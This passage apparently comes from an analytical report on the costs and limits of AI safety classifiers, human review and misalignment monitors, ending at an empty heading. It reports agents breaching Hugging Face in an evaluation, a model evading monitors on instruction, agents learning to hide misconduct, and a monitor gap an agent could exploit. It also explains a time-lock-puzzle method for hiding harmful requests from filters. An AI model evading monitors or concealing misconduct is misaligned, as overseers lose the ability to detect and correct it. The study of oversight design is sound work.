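| Response | What a false alarm costs | Assumed cost | Precision needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Some privacy | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Ask the user to confirm | A few seconds | 0.1 | 0.005% |
| Fall back to a weaker model | A worse answer | 0.5 | 0.025% |
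| Refuse | No answer | 1 | 0.05% |
| Pause a long task | Up to several hours of work | 50 | 2.4% |
| Send to a reviewer | Staff time and more privacy | 5 | 0.25% |
| Suspend the account | Days without the tool | 1,000 | 33% |
| Tell the authorities | A police inquiry into an innocent person | 100,000 | 98% |

In the billion-exchange example, 0.19% of flags are correct. At that rate, a single flag is enough to justify a confirmation, a fallback or a refusal, but an operator needs more evidence to justify a pause, a human review, a suspension or a police report.

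### What each response can prevent

The table assumes that every response prevents the same amount of harm, which isn't true. Logging doesn't prevent any harm at the time, though it later helps the operator see whether an account has a pattern of suspicious requests. It also means keeping conversations that the company might otherwise have deleted.

Asking the user to confirm works against an agent's mistakes, because the user knows, for example, whether they wanted a coding agent to delete a folder. It doesn't work against a malicious user, who will click "yes". Honest users may also stop reading the prompts if nearly all of them are false alarms.

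Falling back to a weaker model prevents only the extra harm a user could have done with the stronger one. Anthropic says Opus 5, the fallback for biology, cannot give a malicious user as much help as Fable 5. If the weaker model could help as much, the operator would have to refuse instead. A refusal protects against misuse of both models, but a harmless user gets no answer.

How much a pause disrupts a user's work depends mostly on whether the task can resume. If it can, a user who approves the paused action within a minute loses only that minute. Otherwise, the user loses all work since the last save and may have to clean up a half-finished change.

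Suspension can prevent more harm than any single block because it also stops the attacker's next attempts, at least until they open another account. But it stops all of a harmless user's work with the tool, not just one answer. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a customer describes passing an identity check in August 2025 but losing access without explanation, which brought their projects to a standstill. That lockout followed an identity check rather than a safety flag, but a wrongly suspended user would be in much the same position. A quick appeal would lower C and therefore the precision needed to justify a suspension.

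Reporting an exchange to the police requires near certainty, and no classifier discussed so far comes close to that on live traffic. People therefore have to read the conversation first, so the number of reviewers limits how many flags can lead to anything more serious than a refusal.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each flag. The 500,000 flags in the example would take 25,000 hours a day, or about 3,100 people on eight-hour shifts. Covering all seven days with reviewers who each work five would take about 4,400 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. Each reviewer would read 160 flags a shift and find a correct one about once every three shifts.

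Operators can reduce this work by having a second model triage the flags, by reading only a random sample or by reviewing all of an account's flags together. The assumptions for the table below are that triage clears 98% of false flags and 5% of true ones, that each flagged account has five flags, and that a reviewer can judge an account in six minutes.

| Method | Items to review a day | Hours | Reviewers on shift | True flags that reach a reviewer |
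|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | 500,000 flags | 25,000 | 3,100 | 950 |
| Automated triage | 10,900 flags | 545 | 68 | 902 |
| Random 1% sample | 5,000 flags | 250 | 31 | about 10 |
| Group by account | 100,000 accounts | 10,000 | 1,250 | 950 |

Of the methods that still find most of the harm, triage saves the most work. Its main weakness is that the two models may make the same mistakes, as in a cascade, and nobody will read a harmful exchange that triage clears. An operator can check for this by having people read a small random sample of cleared flags.

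Reviewing a sample of flags works well for measuring precision, but a 1% sample misses 99% of the true flags. Grouping flags by account gives the reviewer more context, and a series of ordinary questions about one laboratory method may look different when read together. But an attacker who spreads ten requests over ten accounts appears as ten people with one flag each. Reviewers who start with the most-flagged accounts may also spend much of their time reading biologists' legitimate work.

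Triage also makes reviewers' confirmations more reliable. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of truly harmful flags and mislabel 1% of harmless ones. If they read every flag, they will confirm 855 harmful exchanges and wrongly confirm about 5,000 harmless ones, so only 15% of their confirmations will be right. After triage, they will confirm 812 harmful exchanges and about 100 harmless ones, so 89% will be right. By the table's standard, a confirmation is enough to suspend an account only after triage, and in neither case is it enough for a police report.

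### People who rarely find anything

The 90% recognition rate may fall when harm is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. They also gave up sooner on images without a tool when tools were rare.

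Professionals show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half were positive, they missed 12%.

Reviewing a conversation differs from searching a picture because the reviewer reads a short text, usually knows what the classifier suspected and has no small object to overlook. But the effect also occurs with email. In *Hacking the Human* (2018), Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock gave people 300 emails to process in a simulated office job. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they were more common.

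Rarity can also push people towards more false alarms. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues asked participants to decide which research proposals were unethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants began to reject proposals they would previously have accepted. Content review may resemble this task more than it resembles baggage screening, because reviewers often have to decide where a boundary lies. A reviewer might therefore miss a disguised attack and also become stricter about borderline exchanges on biology. None of these experiments tested people who review chatbot conversations, so the size of either effect on them is uncertain.

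If the baggage-screening figures did carry over, triage could increase the number of attackers caught even though it discards some harmful flags. Far fewer than 1% of the 500,000 flags are harmful, so reviewers reading all of them would miss at least 30% of the 950 harmful ones and find at most 665. After triage, 902 harmful flags would remain, making up about 8% of the total. Reviewers would then miss about 16% of them and find roughly 758.

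Operators can also borrow a method from airports, which insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. Adding 1,000 known harmful exchanges to the triaged queue as tests would double the harmful share to 16% and increase reviewers' work by 9%. It would also show how many of the tests reviewers miss, though this would understate how often they miss real attacks if the tests were easier to recognise.

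### Using evidence about the account

Rereading each flagged exchange during triage raises the share of harmful exchanges among those that stay flagged. An operator can also raise this share by considering who sent the request and what else they have asked.

After one flag in the example, the odds of harm are about 1 to 526. Suppose the account's next exchange is also flagged, and that an attacker would follow one harmful request with another. If false flags were independent, the second flag would multiply the odds by 0.95/0.0005, or 1,900, raising the probability of harm to 78%. But if false flags cluster among biologists at 5% per exchange, as in the earlier session example, it would multiply them by only 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the probability would be 3.5%. By the table's standard, that is barely enough to pause a task and far too low to suspend an account.

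Evidence of a different kind helps more than another flag on the same subject. A biologist might often ask about pathogens, but a request to hide an order from a DNA supplier's safety checks would be unusual even for a biologist. An operator can use such evidence only if its system can connect conversations. OpenAI improved how its safeguards for Astra handle context across conversations, and expanded the context that its monitoring uses for high-risk users. Connecting conversations reduces users' privacy, because the company has to keep or summarise earlier ones to compare them with later ones.

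Splitting users by risk changes precision even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose the operator can identify a higher-risk group that accounts for 1% of traffic but half of harmful exchanges.

| Group | Exchanges | Harmful exchanges | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1 billion | 1,000 | 950 | 500,000 | 0.19% |
| Higher-risk accounts | 10 million | 500 | 475 | 5,000 | 8.7% |
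| Everyone else | 990 million | 500 | 475 | 495,000 | 0.10% |

A flag on a higher-risk account is about 90 times as likely to be correct as a flag on any other account. According to the earlier table, the higher-risk flag would justify a human review or a pause straight away, while the other would justify only a refusal or something milder.

Splitting the users doesn't reduce the total number of false alarms unless the operator also treats the groups differently. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold for the higher-risk group, which raises recall there to 99% and the false positive rate to 0.4%. The operator also raises the threshold for everyone else, which lowers recall to 93% and the false positive rate to 0.02%. The system then catches 960 harmful exchanges, ten more than before, and raises about 238,000 false alarms, fewer than half as many as before.

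Harmless users in the higher-risk group bear much of the burden of this improvement. They get a false flag once in 250 exchanges, 20 times as often as everyone else. If the risk assessment didn't predict misuse, the higher-risk group would send only 10 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. Compared with using the looser threshold for everyone, the group's stricter threshold would then add 38,000 false flags and catch about one more harmful exchange. An operator should therefore test whether the risk assessment predicts confirmed misuse before relying on it, and shouldn't count earlier flags as confirmed misuse.

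Looser limits for trusted users work in the opposite direction. Suppose verified professionals receive 200,000 of the 500,000 false flags but send only 5 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges. Exempting them would remove two-fifths of the false alarms and lose about five catches, raising precision among the remaining flags from 0.19% to 0.31%. If a catch is worth 2,000 false alarms, the exemption is worthwhile until it loses about 100 catches. Attackers have good reason to push losses towards that number, because an exempt account is more useful to them than an ordinary one. A verification programme therefore has to check who its users are and prevent account takeovers.

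### Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* checks people and organisations in advance, which supplies some of the context that a classifier can't get from the text. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
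| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red teams must also show evidence such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves the test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Even with that access, it forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, and it warns approved users that the classifiers may still block permitted work.

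To guard against stolen access, members of the Red Team tier need phishing-resistant logins, background checks and devices that the organisation controls. From December 15, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived software keys, which a thief could use from anywhere.

For biology, Anthropic developed a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Participants can use Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research, while the safeguards in other areas stay in place. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 in September, it had enrolled the first participants and planned to admit more of the life sciences community. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that vetted organisations can also get the newer model through the verification programmes.

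Early accounts suggest that approval for security work could be quick. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes a blocked request, then approval for dual-use security work a few days after applying. The approval did not cover writing ransomware, but Helton thought the controls were closer to a suggestion than a hard barrier. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was approved in three hours. It inferred from early cases that Anthropic favoured people with public work tied to a specific organisation. These individual experiences predate the October changes, so they are weak evidence of typical waiting times or refusals now.

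### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI's equivalent for security is Daybreak. Its Blue tier covers defensive work such as malware analysis and checking patches, and its Red tier covers advanced, authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI leaves the looser safeguards off by default, so approved users must turn them on for work that needs them. This sensibly limits the exemption, since most of a security professional's requests probably don't need it.

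Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members also go through identity checks, including government ID. Since September 1, 2026, they have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Members who don't comply return to the standard level of model access.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions with service agreements with the company. Approved institutions can get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but the models still block content associated with weaponization, and OpenAI still monitors for abuse. The company admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing useful work.

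### Privacy, records and unequal access

Some users object to handing over identity documents at all. One customer argued on OpenAI's forum, in *We need to talk about org verification*, that collecting government IDs undermines privacy and isn't effective. The complaint was about an earlier check for access to ordinary new models, where the security benefit was less obvious. Identity checks are easier to justify when approval unlocks help with writing exploits, but a leak of the documents would do just as much damage.

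Anthropic requires data retention for the cyber programme so that it can look for misuse, and an October version of Anthropic's page says the programme requires human review of automated flags by default. OpenAI's Daybreak approval likewise doesn't include zero data retention, under which OpenAI would keep no conversations. Without records, a company can't combine evidence across conversations or check whether a flag was right. But a security team's conversations may describe unrepaired weaknesses in its own systems, the information it would least want another company to store.

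Anthropic's proposed answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began developing with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the records in its own cloud, and by default its staff do any human review. Eligible organisations can use the models without data retention until the system is ready. The system should work well against a rogue employee or a stolen account, since the customer wants to catch both. It offers less protection if the organisation itself is the attacker, so protection in that case depends heavily on the checks made before the organisation is approved.

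Access also depends on who employs the applicant. An independent penetration tester can't get Anthropic's Red Team tier, and a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration. In October Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and that it considers the legal environment in which an applicant operates. At the September launch, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. A skilled defender at a small firm outside the US may therefore work under the strictest safeguards despite facing the same attackers as a large American bank.

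The two companies' positions shifted during 2026. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. By late 2026, Anthropic was accepting individuals for defensive work with its Mythos models. OpenAI still accepted individuals for Daybreak Blue, but that tier kept the standard safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Looser safeguards on those models required Daybreak Red, which wasn't open to individuals.

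Restricting access to organisations makes verification easier, because business registries, certifications and past work are harder to fake than one person's story. It doesn't prove that independent researchers are more dangerous. Rates of misuse and wrongful rejection for each group would help show whether they are, but the programme pages don't include either.

### Alerts about OpenAI's own agents

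Companies also have to decide how to respond when a monitor flags their own AI agents. In March 2026 OpenAI published results from a monitor that checks its internal coding agents for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what people intended. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

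That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for one or two people to read even if each takes an hour. If the total was 20 million runs, the monitor raised about one alert per 20,000 runs. Review was manageable partly because internal traffic is small. At the same rate, a billion exchanges a day would produce 50,000 alerts daily. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and the reported total doesn't show how many of the others were false alarms.

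The absence of top-level alerts doesn't show that no serious case occurred. If the monitor catches 10% of such cases, there is about a 5% chance that 28 of them would produce no alert. If it catches 1%, the same is true of about 300 cases. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but it tests recall only on behaviour that people noticed, and a scheming agent would presumably try to avoid notice. The red-team results could provide a better estimate if OpenAI published how many simulated attacks the monitor missed.

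Monitoring can't detect problems in activity it doesn't cover. Agents in a security evaluation compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring had not covered every run, in training or elsewhere, in which models used tools.

OpenAI then expanded the monitoring and adopted a stricter rule for the most serious alerts. Probes check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which takes substantial computing power. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They must pause the activity unless they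 conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the flag is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same 30-minute limits.

This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Under an ordinary review process, an agent might keep running until someone confirmed a problem, which could take days. Here uncertainty alone is enough for a pause. The rule also raises the precision of the pauses. Suppose one top-priority alert in 100 is real, and staff can clear 90% of the false ones in time. They would pause about 11 times, and one of those pauses would be correct, a precision of 9%. A needless pause in training may waste a lot of computing time, but OpenAI can usually restart the run, whereas it can't undo a break-in.

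Under this rule, an agent can still keep acting for an hour after the system first detects a problem if both steps take the full 30 minutes. At 50 tokens a second, it would write 180,000 tokens in that time. Staff under pressure to keep a training run on schedule may also be too quick to dismiss an alert as false. OpenAI could check for this by having people outside the project review a sample of dismissed alerts. The August announcement doesn't give the number of top-priority alerts, the share that staff dismissed or the share of real breaches that the system catches.

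### The monitor for OpenAI's customers

OpenAI runs a similar monitor on agents that its customers use. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for developers, says a flag means only that an agent's actions need review, not that the user broke a rule or the agent disobeyed. That is the right way to treat a flag of unknown precision, but the automatic response can be severe. When the monitor stops a conversation in the API, OpenAI offers no general way to resume it and tells developers not to retry the blocked work automatically, so a false alarm can permanently end a long task.

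A correct alarm may also come too late. The monitor checks actions asynchronously, so an agent may have deleted a file or sent sensitive data before the monitor flags the action, and stopping the conversation doesn't reverse that. OpenAI advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions, since approval takes only a moment and happens before the agent acts.

The monitor can automatically stop a conversation only if the customer's software uses certain methods of preserving context between requests. Otherwise, it can only send alerts. It doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions API, another way of connecting to OpenAI's models. An alert gives at most a category of concern, not a transcript, so customers need their own records to work out whether it was right. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and that the alerts are not a complete audit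 history, so a customer who receives no alerts can't conclude that its agents did nothing wrong.

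## Adding up the cost of checking

The case for guarding a large model with a small one is that judging an answer often takes less work than producing it (the generator–verifier gap). Even when each check costs little, the cost per harmful output caught can be high, because nearly all checks find nothing.

### Where the idea comes from

The clearest examples come from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With 20 points there are about 60 quadrillion conceivable round trips, most of which may use links that don't exist. To check one proposed trip, a computer only has to confirm that its 20 links exist and that no point repeats.

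Computer scientists call a task quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the class P contains the problems it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that the two classes are the same. If they are different, no method can quickly find a Hamiltonian cycle in every network that has one.

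*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used this problem to study the generator–verifier gap in language models. The researchers trained two kinds of checker from Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, to prefer correct cycles to incorrect ones. One kind scored a cycle by the probability that the model assigned to it. This kind learned to check cycles at least about as well as the other, but it did not learn to generate correct ones, even though its scoring method might have suggested that it would.

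Machine-learning researchers have mostly used the gap as an engineering tool, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026). For example, a model can write several answers, judge them and learn from the best. This works only if the model judges better than it writes, and the evidence for that is mixed. *The Future of Facts* cites Stroebl and colleagues, who showed that the assumption is fragile when the checker makes mistakes, and West and colleagues, who studied tasks where models generate better than they verify. Huang and colleagues have argued that the two abilities converge as a model repeatedly trains on its own judgments, so the gap may not last.

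The evidence for small checkers is more direct in content moderation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reads a policy and reasons about whether a text violates it. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives it an F1 score of 82.9% on a 2022 moderation test, against 79.8% for the general model GPT-5 Thinking. On ToxicChat, a test of chatbot requests, GPT-5 Thinking scored slightly higher, at 81.0% against 79.9%. The harm in such tests is usually visible in the text, so the results may not carry over to disguised weapons research. F1 scores around 80% are also much too low for blocking answers at scale.

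### From cost per check to cost per catch

All these comparisons concern a single item. A check for a Hamiltonian cycle also never makes a mistake, so complexity theory has no need to count the cost of false alarms. An operator does, and the cost that matters most to them is the cost of each harmful exchange they catch:

cost per true catch = (c + flag rate × h + (1 − π)f × u) / (πr)

Here, c is the compute cost of checking one exchange, h is the average cost of handling a flag, and u is the cost of a false alarm to the user. As before, π is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. The numerator is the average cost per exchange, and the denominator is the share of exchanges that are true catches.

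In the billion-exchange example, suppose the checker reads 2,000 tokens per exchange, covering the request, the answer and the policy, and writes 200 tokens of reasoning. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. At those prices, a check costs 0.021 cents. If the large model costs $10 per million tokens written, a 500-token answer costs half a cent, and the check adds about 4% to that cost.

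Suppose also that reviewers read 1% of flags, that each review takes three minutes at $40 an hour, or $2, and that each false alarm costs a user 10 cents. The daily cost is then $210,000 for compute, $10,000 for review and $50,000 for users. The total is $270,000, or $284 for each of the 950 catches. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Compute | Review | Users | Total per day | Cost per true catch |
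|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $210,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $270,000 | $284 |
| Base rate of 1 in 100,000 | $210,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $270,000 | $28 |
| Base rate of 1 in 10 million | $210,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $270,000 | $2,842 |
| False positive rate of 0.005% | $210,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $216,000 | $227 |
| False positive rate of 1% | $210,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,410,000 | $1,484 |
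| People read every flag | $210,000 | $1,002,000 | $50,000 | $1,262,000 | $1,328 |
| Probe first, full check on 5.5% of traffic | $12,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $72,000 | $75 |

The base rate hardly affects the total cost of checking, but it determines the cost per catch. If 1 exchange in 1 million is harmful, the operator pays for about 1.05 million checks for each harmful exchange stopped. At about a fiftieth of a cent per check, that comes to $221 of compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculated the cost of their cascades using only harmless inputs, because they assumed that harmful ones were a negligible share of real traffic. On that assumption, almost all the compute goes to checking harmless exchanges.

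Compute is the largest cost in the starting case. Review costs more than compute once people read more than about a fifth of the flags, and the cost to users exceeds compute once the false positive rate passes 0.21%. With a probe as the first stage, the compute cost drops so far that false alarms account for 70% of the total, even at a false positive rate of 0.05%. An operator who has already made checking cheap will therefore save more by reducing false alarms than by reducing compute further.

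The total depends heavily on the estimate of 10 cents per false alarm. If each false alarm instead took ten minutes of a researcher's time, worth $10, users would lose $5 million a day and each catch would cost about $5,500. Most false alarms probably cost much less than $10. But if false alarms cluster among biologists and security testers, an estimate based on a casual user's irritation will be too low.

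Compute costs can also determine whether a check is worth running. The earlier threshold examples valued a catch at 2,000 false alarms, which is $200 at 10 cents each. By that standard, checking every exchange with the reasoning model is too expensive at $284 per catch, but the version with a probe is worth running at $75. If a miss costs $1,000 on average, both are worth running. The threshold rule left out compute because a single-stage check costs the same to run at any threshold.

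Fixed costs make each catch more expensive for small operators. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on training classifiers, red-teaming and staff. That adds about $29 to the cost of each catch at a billion exchanges a day, but about $29,000 at a million exchanges a day with the same base rate.

Longer inputs also make checking more expensive. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that input tokens make up the vast majority of the tokens a model processes. If a user supplies 50,000 tokens of code and gets a 500-token answer, having the small checker read the exchange costs about 0.38 cents, 18 times as much as the whole check in the example.

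### What the published overheads measure

Companies usually publish the cost of checking as a percentage, but they don't all take it of the same thing.

| System | Published figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 23.7% | Compute without the classifiers |
| Anthropic's final 2026 system | 3.5% | Cost of the rebuilt 2025 classifiers |
| The same 2026 system | About 1% | Compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
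| OpenAI's safety reasoning in some launches | Up to 16% | Total compute |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% | Inference compute being monitored |

The three Anthropic figures are consistent. If the rebuilt classifiers also used 23.7% as much compute as the model they guarded, 3.5% of that would be 0.8%, close to the published 1%. The fall from 23.7% to 3.5% is therefore a nearly 30-fold saving, rather than the sevenfold one it might appear to be.

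The 16% comes from OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of safety compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. It considers the tool's reasoning too slow and expensive to run on all content, so smaller classifiers select the content it checks. If "total compute" includes the safety reasoning, 16% of the total equals 19% of the rest. That is close to the August figure for agent monitoring, probably by coincidence, since the two systems detect different things.

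The percentage that a checker adds to inference costs also depends on how expensive the guarded model is. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues. The same checker would add only about 6% to the cost of a model four times as expensive, although each check would cost the same.

### Why monitoring agents costs more

Anthropic's system screens for one narrow kind of harm, help with weapons, mostly in single exchanges. OpenAI wants to detect unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, which might each develop over hours of an agent's work. Deleting a folder could be sabotage or routine maintenance, depending on what the user asked for and what the agent did earlier.

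OpenAI says the 20% compute figure for its safety monitoring varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson attributed the figure to internal research, so it may not apply to monitoring customers' agents.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four layers: activation probes, a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that the reviewer also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass, in case they missed something. That percentage is almost as high as the share of activity that the probe escalates in Anthropic's system. The most advanced training runs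 and OpenAI's internal coding traffic skip the probes, so the reviewer reads all of it.

Invented figures show how this could add up to 20%. Suppose the reviewer uses half as much compute as the activity it reads. If it read a tenth of the activity that goes through the probes, the overhead for that activity would be 5%. The overhead would be 50% for activity that skips the probes, all of which it would read. If a third of all activity skipped the probes, the average overhead would be 20%, before counting the investigators. The investigators can reconstruct events from earlier transcripts and run code to test what happened, which takes far more compute than producing a score.

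Checking a long run repeatedly takes a lot of compute. A reviewer that reread a 500,000-token run from the beginning every 10,000 tokens would process 12.75 million tokens, about 25 times the length of the run. Reusing earlier calculations reduces the compute needed. Reading only recent work does too, but an agent's latest step may look harmless without the earlier ones.

Checking less often is cheaper but leaves gaps. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research tested the monitor that OpenAI used until July 21. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone the check indefinitely. OpenAI is now moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for its internal coding traffic and most advanced training runs.

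The generator–verifier gap also seems narrower for this kind of work. OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on its Terra and Luna models. Part of the advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol, and Diario TI notes that the company gave no detection rates. But monitoring can't be very cheap if a monitor has to be nearly as capable as the agent to follow what the agent is doing.

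Thorough checking can be expensive. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The models analysed a large message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, at a cost of about $300 per transcript. At the small checker's price, reading 2 million tokens once would cost 15 cents. The extra money paid for stronger models and repeated analysis, but METR still warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

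Hall and Thompson also tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had labelled. At a 5% false positive rate, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on tasks, but only around 80% of cases of agents hiding their abilities. They concluded that such auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet feasible when catching almost every case is very important. With 1 million harmless runs a day, a 5% false positive rate would send 50,000 to an investigator daily.

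Staff time remains a constraint even after this automated filtering. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from the most advanced training runs can page staff at night. Other alerts page them only during working hours, and internal coding traffic triggers no pages. The 20% estimate covers compute and leaves out staff time.

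### A theoretical limit on weaker filters

The economic case for a small checker assumes that it can recognise what a larger model might do. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this assumption can fail completely. Their main result concerns filters that read only the prompt and run significantly faster than the model they guard.

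The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. To make one, choose two large prime numbers, p and q, and multiply them to get n. Then choose a starting number a and a number of steps t. The answer is:

s = a^(2^t) mod n

The expression "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Without p and q, the only known way to find s is to square a, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the previous one.

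Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. For example, let p = 3, q = 11, a = 2 and t = 5, so n = 33. Squaring five times gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The shortcut divides the exponent, 2^5 = 32, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and keeps the remainder, 12. Then 2^12 is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut saves nothing at this size, but it avoids nearly all the work when t is in the billions.

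An attacker can create a puzzle and use its answer as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker then generates an innocent-looking prompt with a language model, substituting these bits for the random numbers the model normally uses to choose its words. The guarded model in the proof can recover the bits from the prompt, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

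This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that there are many possible innocent prompts and that the filter lets nearly all of them through. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model publishes a public key, the result extends to filters with more computing power.

Ball and colleagues also prove that output filters can fail even if they run for longer than the model. For any model, they construct another whose answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the original's, but which are harmful according to a "harmfulness oracle". The oracle stands for the real world, where the consequences of an answer eventually become clear. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain customers.

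The result about outputs matters less for weapons recipes. In the proof, the harmful content is hidden behind a puzzle that no efficient reader could solve, so an ordinary attacker could not use it either. An attacker with a secret key might, but only if the model cooperates. The result is more worrying for complex plans that people would carry out without understanding their effects.

### What the limit leaves open

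The theorems prove that some models defeat every filter of a certain kind, but they don't establish that today's models do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. They argue that the result is still a warning, because attacks cryptographers once considered artificial later caused real losses.

A normal chatbot has no built-in procedure for recovering hidden bits and solving puzzles, so an attacker would have to explain one in the prompt, where a filter could detect it. Anthropic trained the classifiers that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied using rules that prohibited teaching the model new ciphers, so such a classifier could block the explanation without decoding the message.

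The main theorem also doesn't rule out checking the answer. An output classifier could detect a plainly written weapons protocol in the reply even if a prompt filter missed the hidden request. The theorem doesn't cover activation probes either, because it applies to filters without full access to the model's internals. Once the model has decrypted a request, its activations may contain information that the prompt concealed. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters alone can't guarantee safety, which is both a criticism of ordinary classifiers and a reason to use probes.

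Red-teaming gives the best practical evidence against a pessimistic reading, since bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's final system, even though its checks use far less compute than the model. Disguising a request can also make a real model less capable, which doesn't happen to the model in the proof. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Its accuracy dropped from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

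That evidence covers only the attacks that people tried. The difference between 32% and 49% suggests that some disguises reduce the model's ability much less than others, and a better one might preserve nearly all of it.

The theorems that assume the model cooperates with the attacker may become more relevant as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI found no evidence that it hid messages in unrelated text, which is the technique used in the proofs. But NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents learn to conceal misconduct when training penalised them for revealing it. The company therefore leaves the training reward unchanged when a monitor flags a run, which gives up one possible use of the flags.

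### Whether harm is in the text

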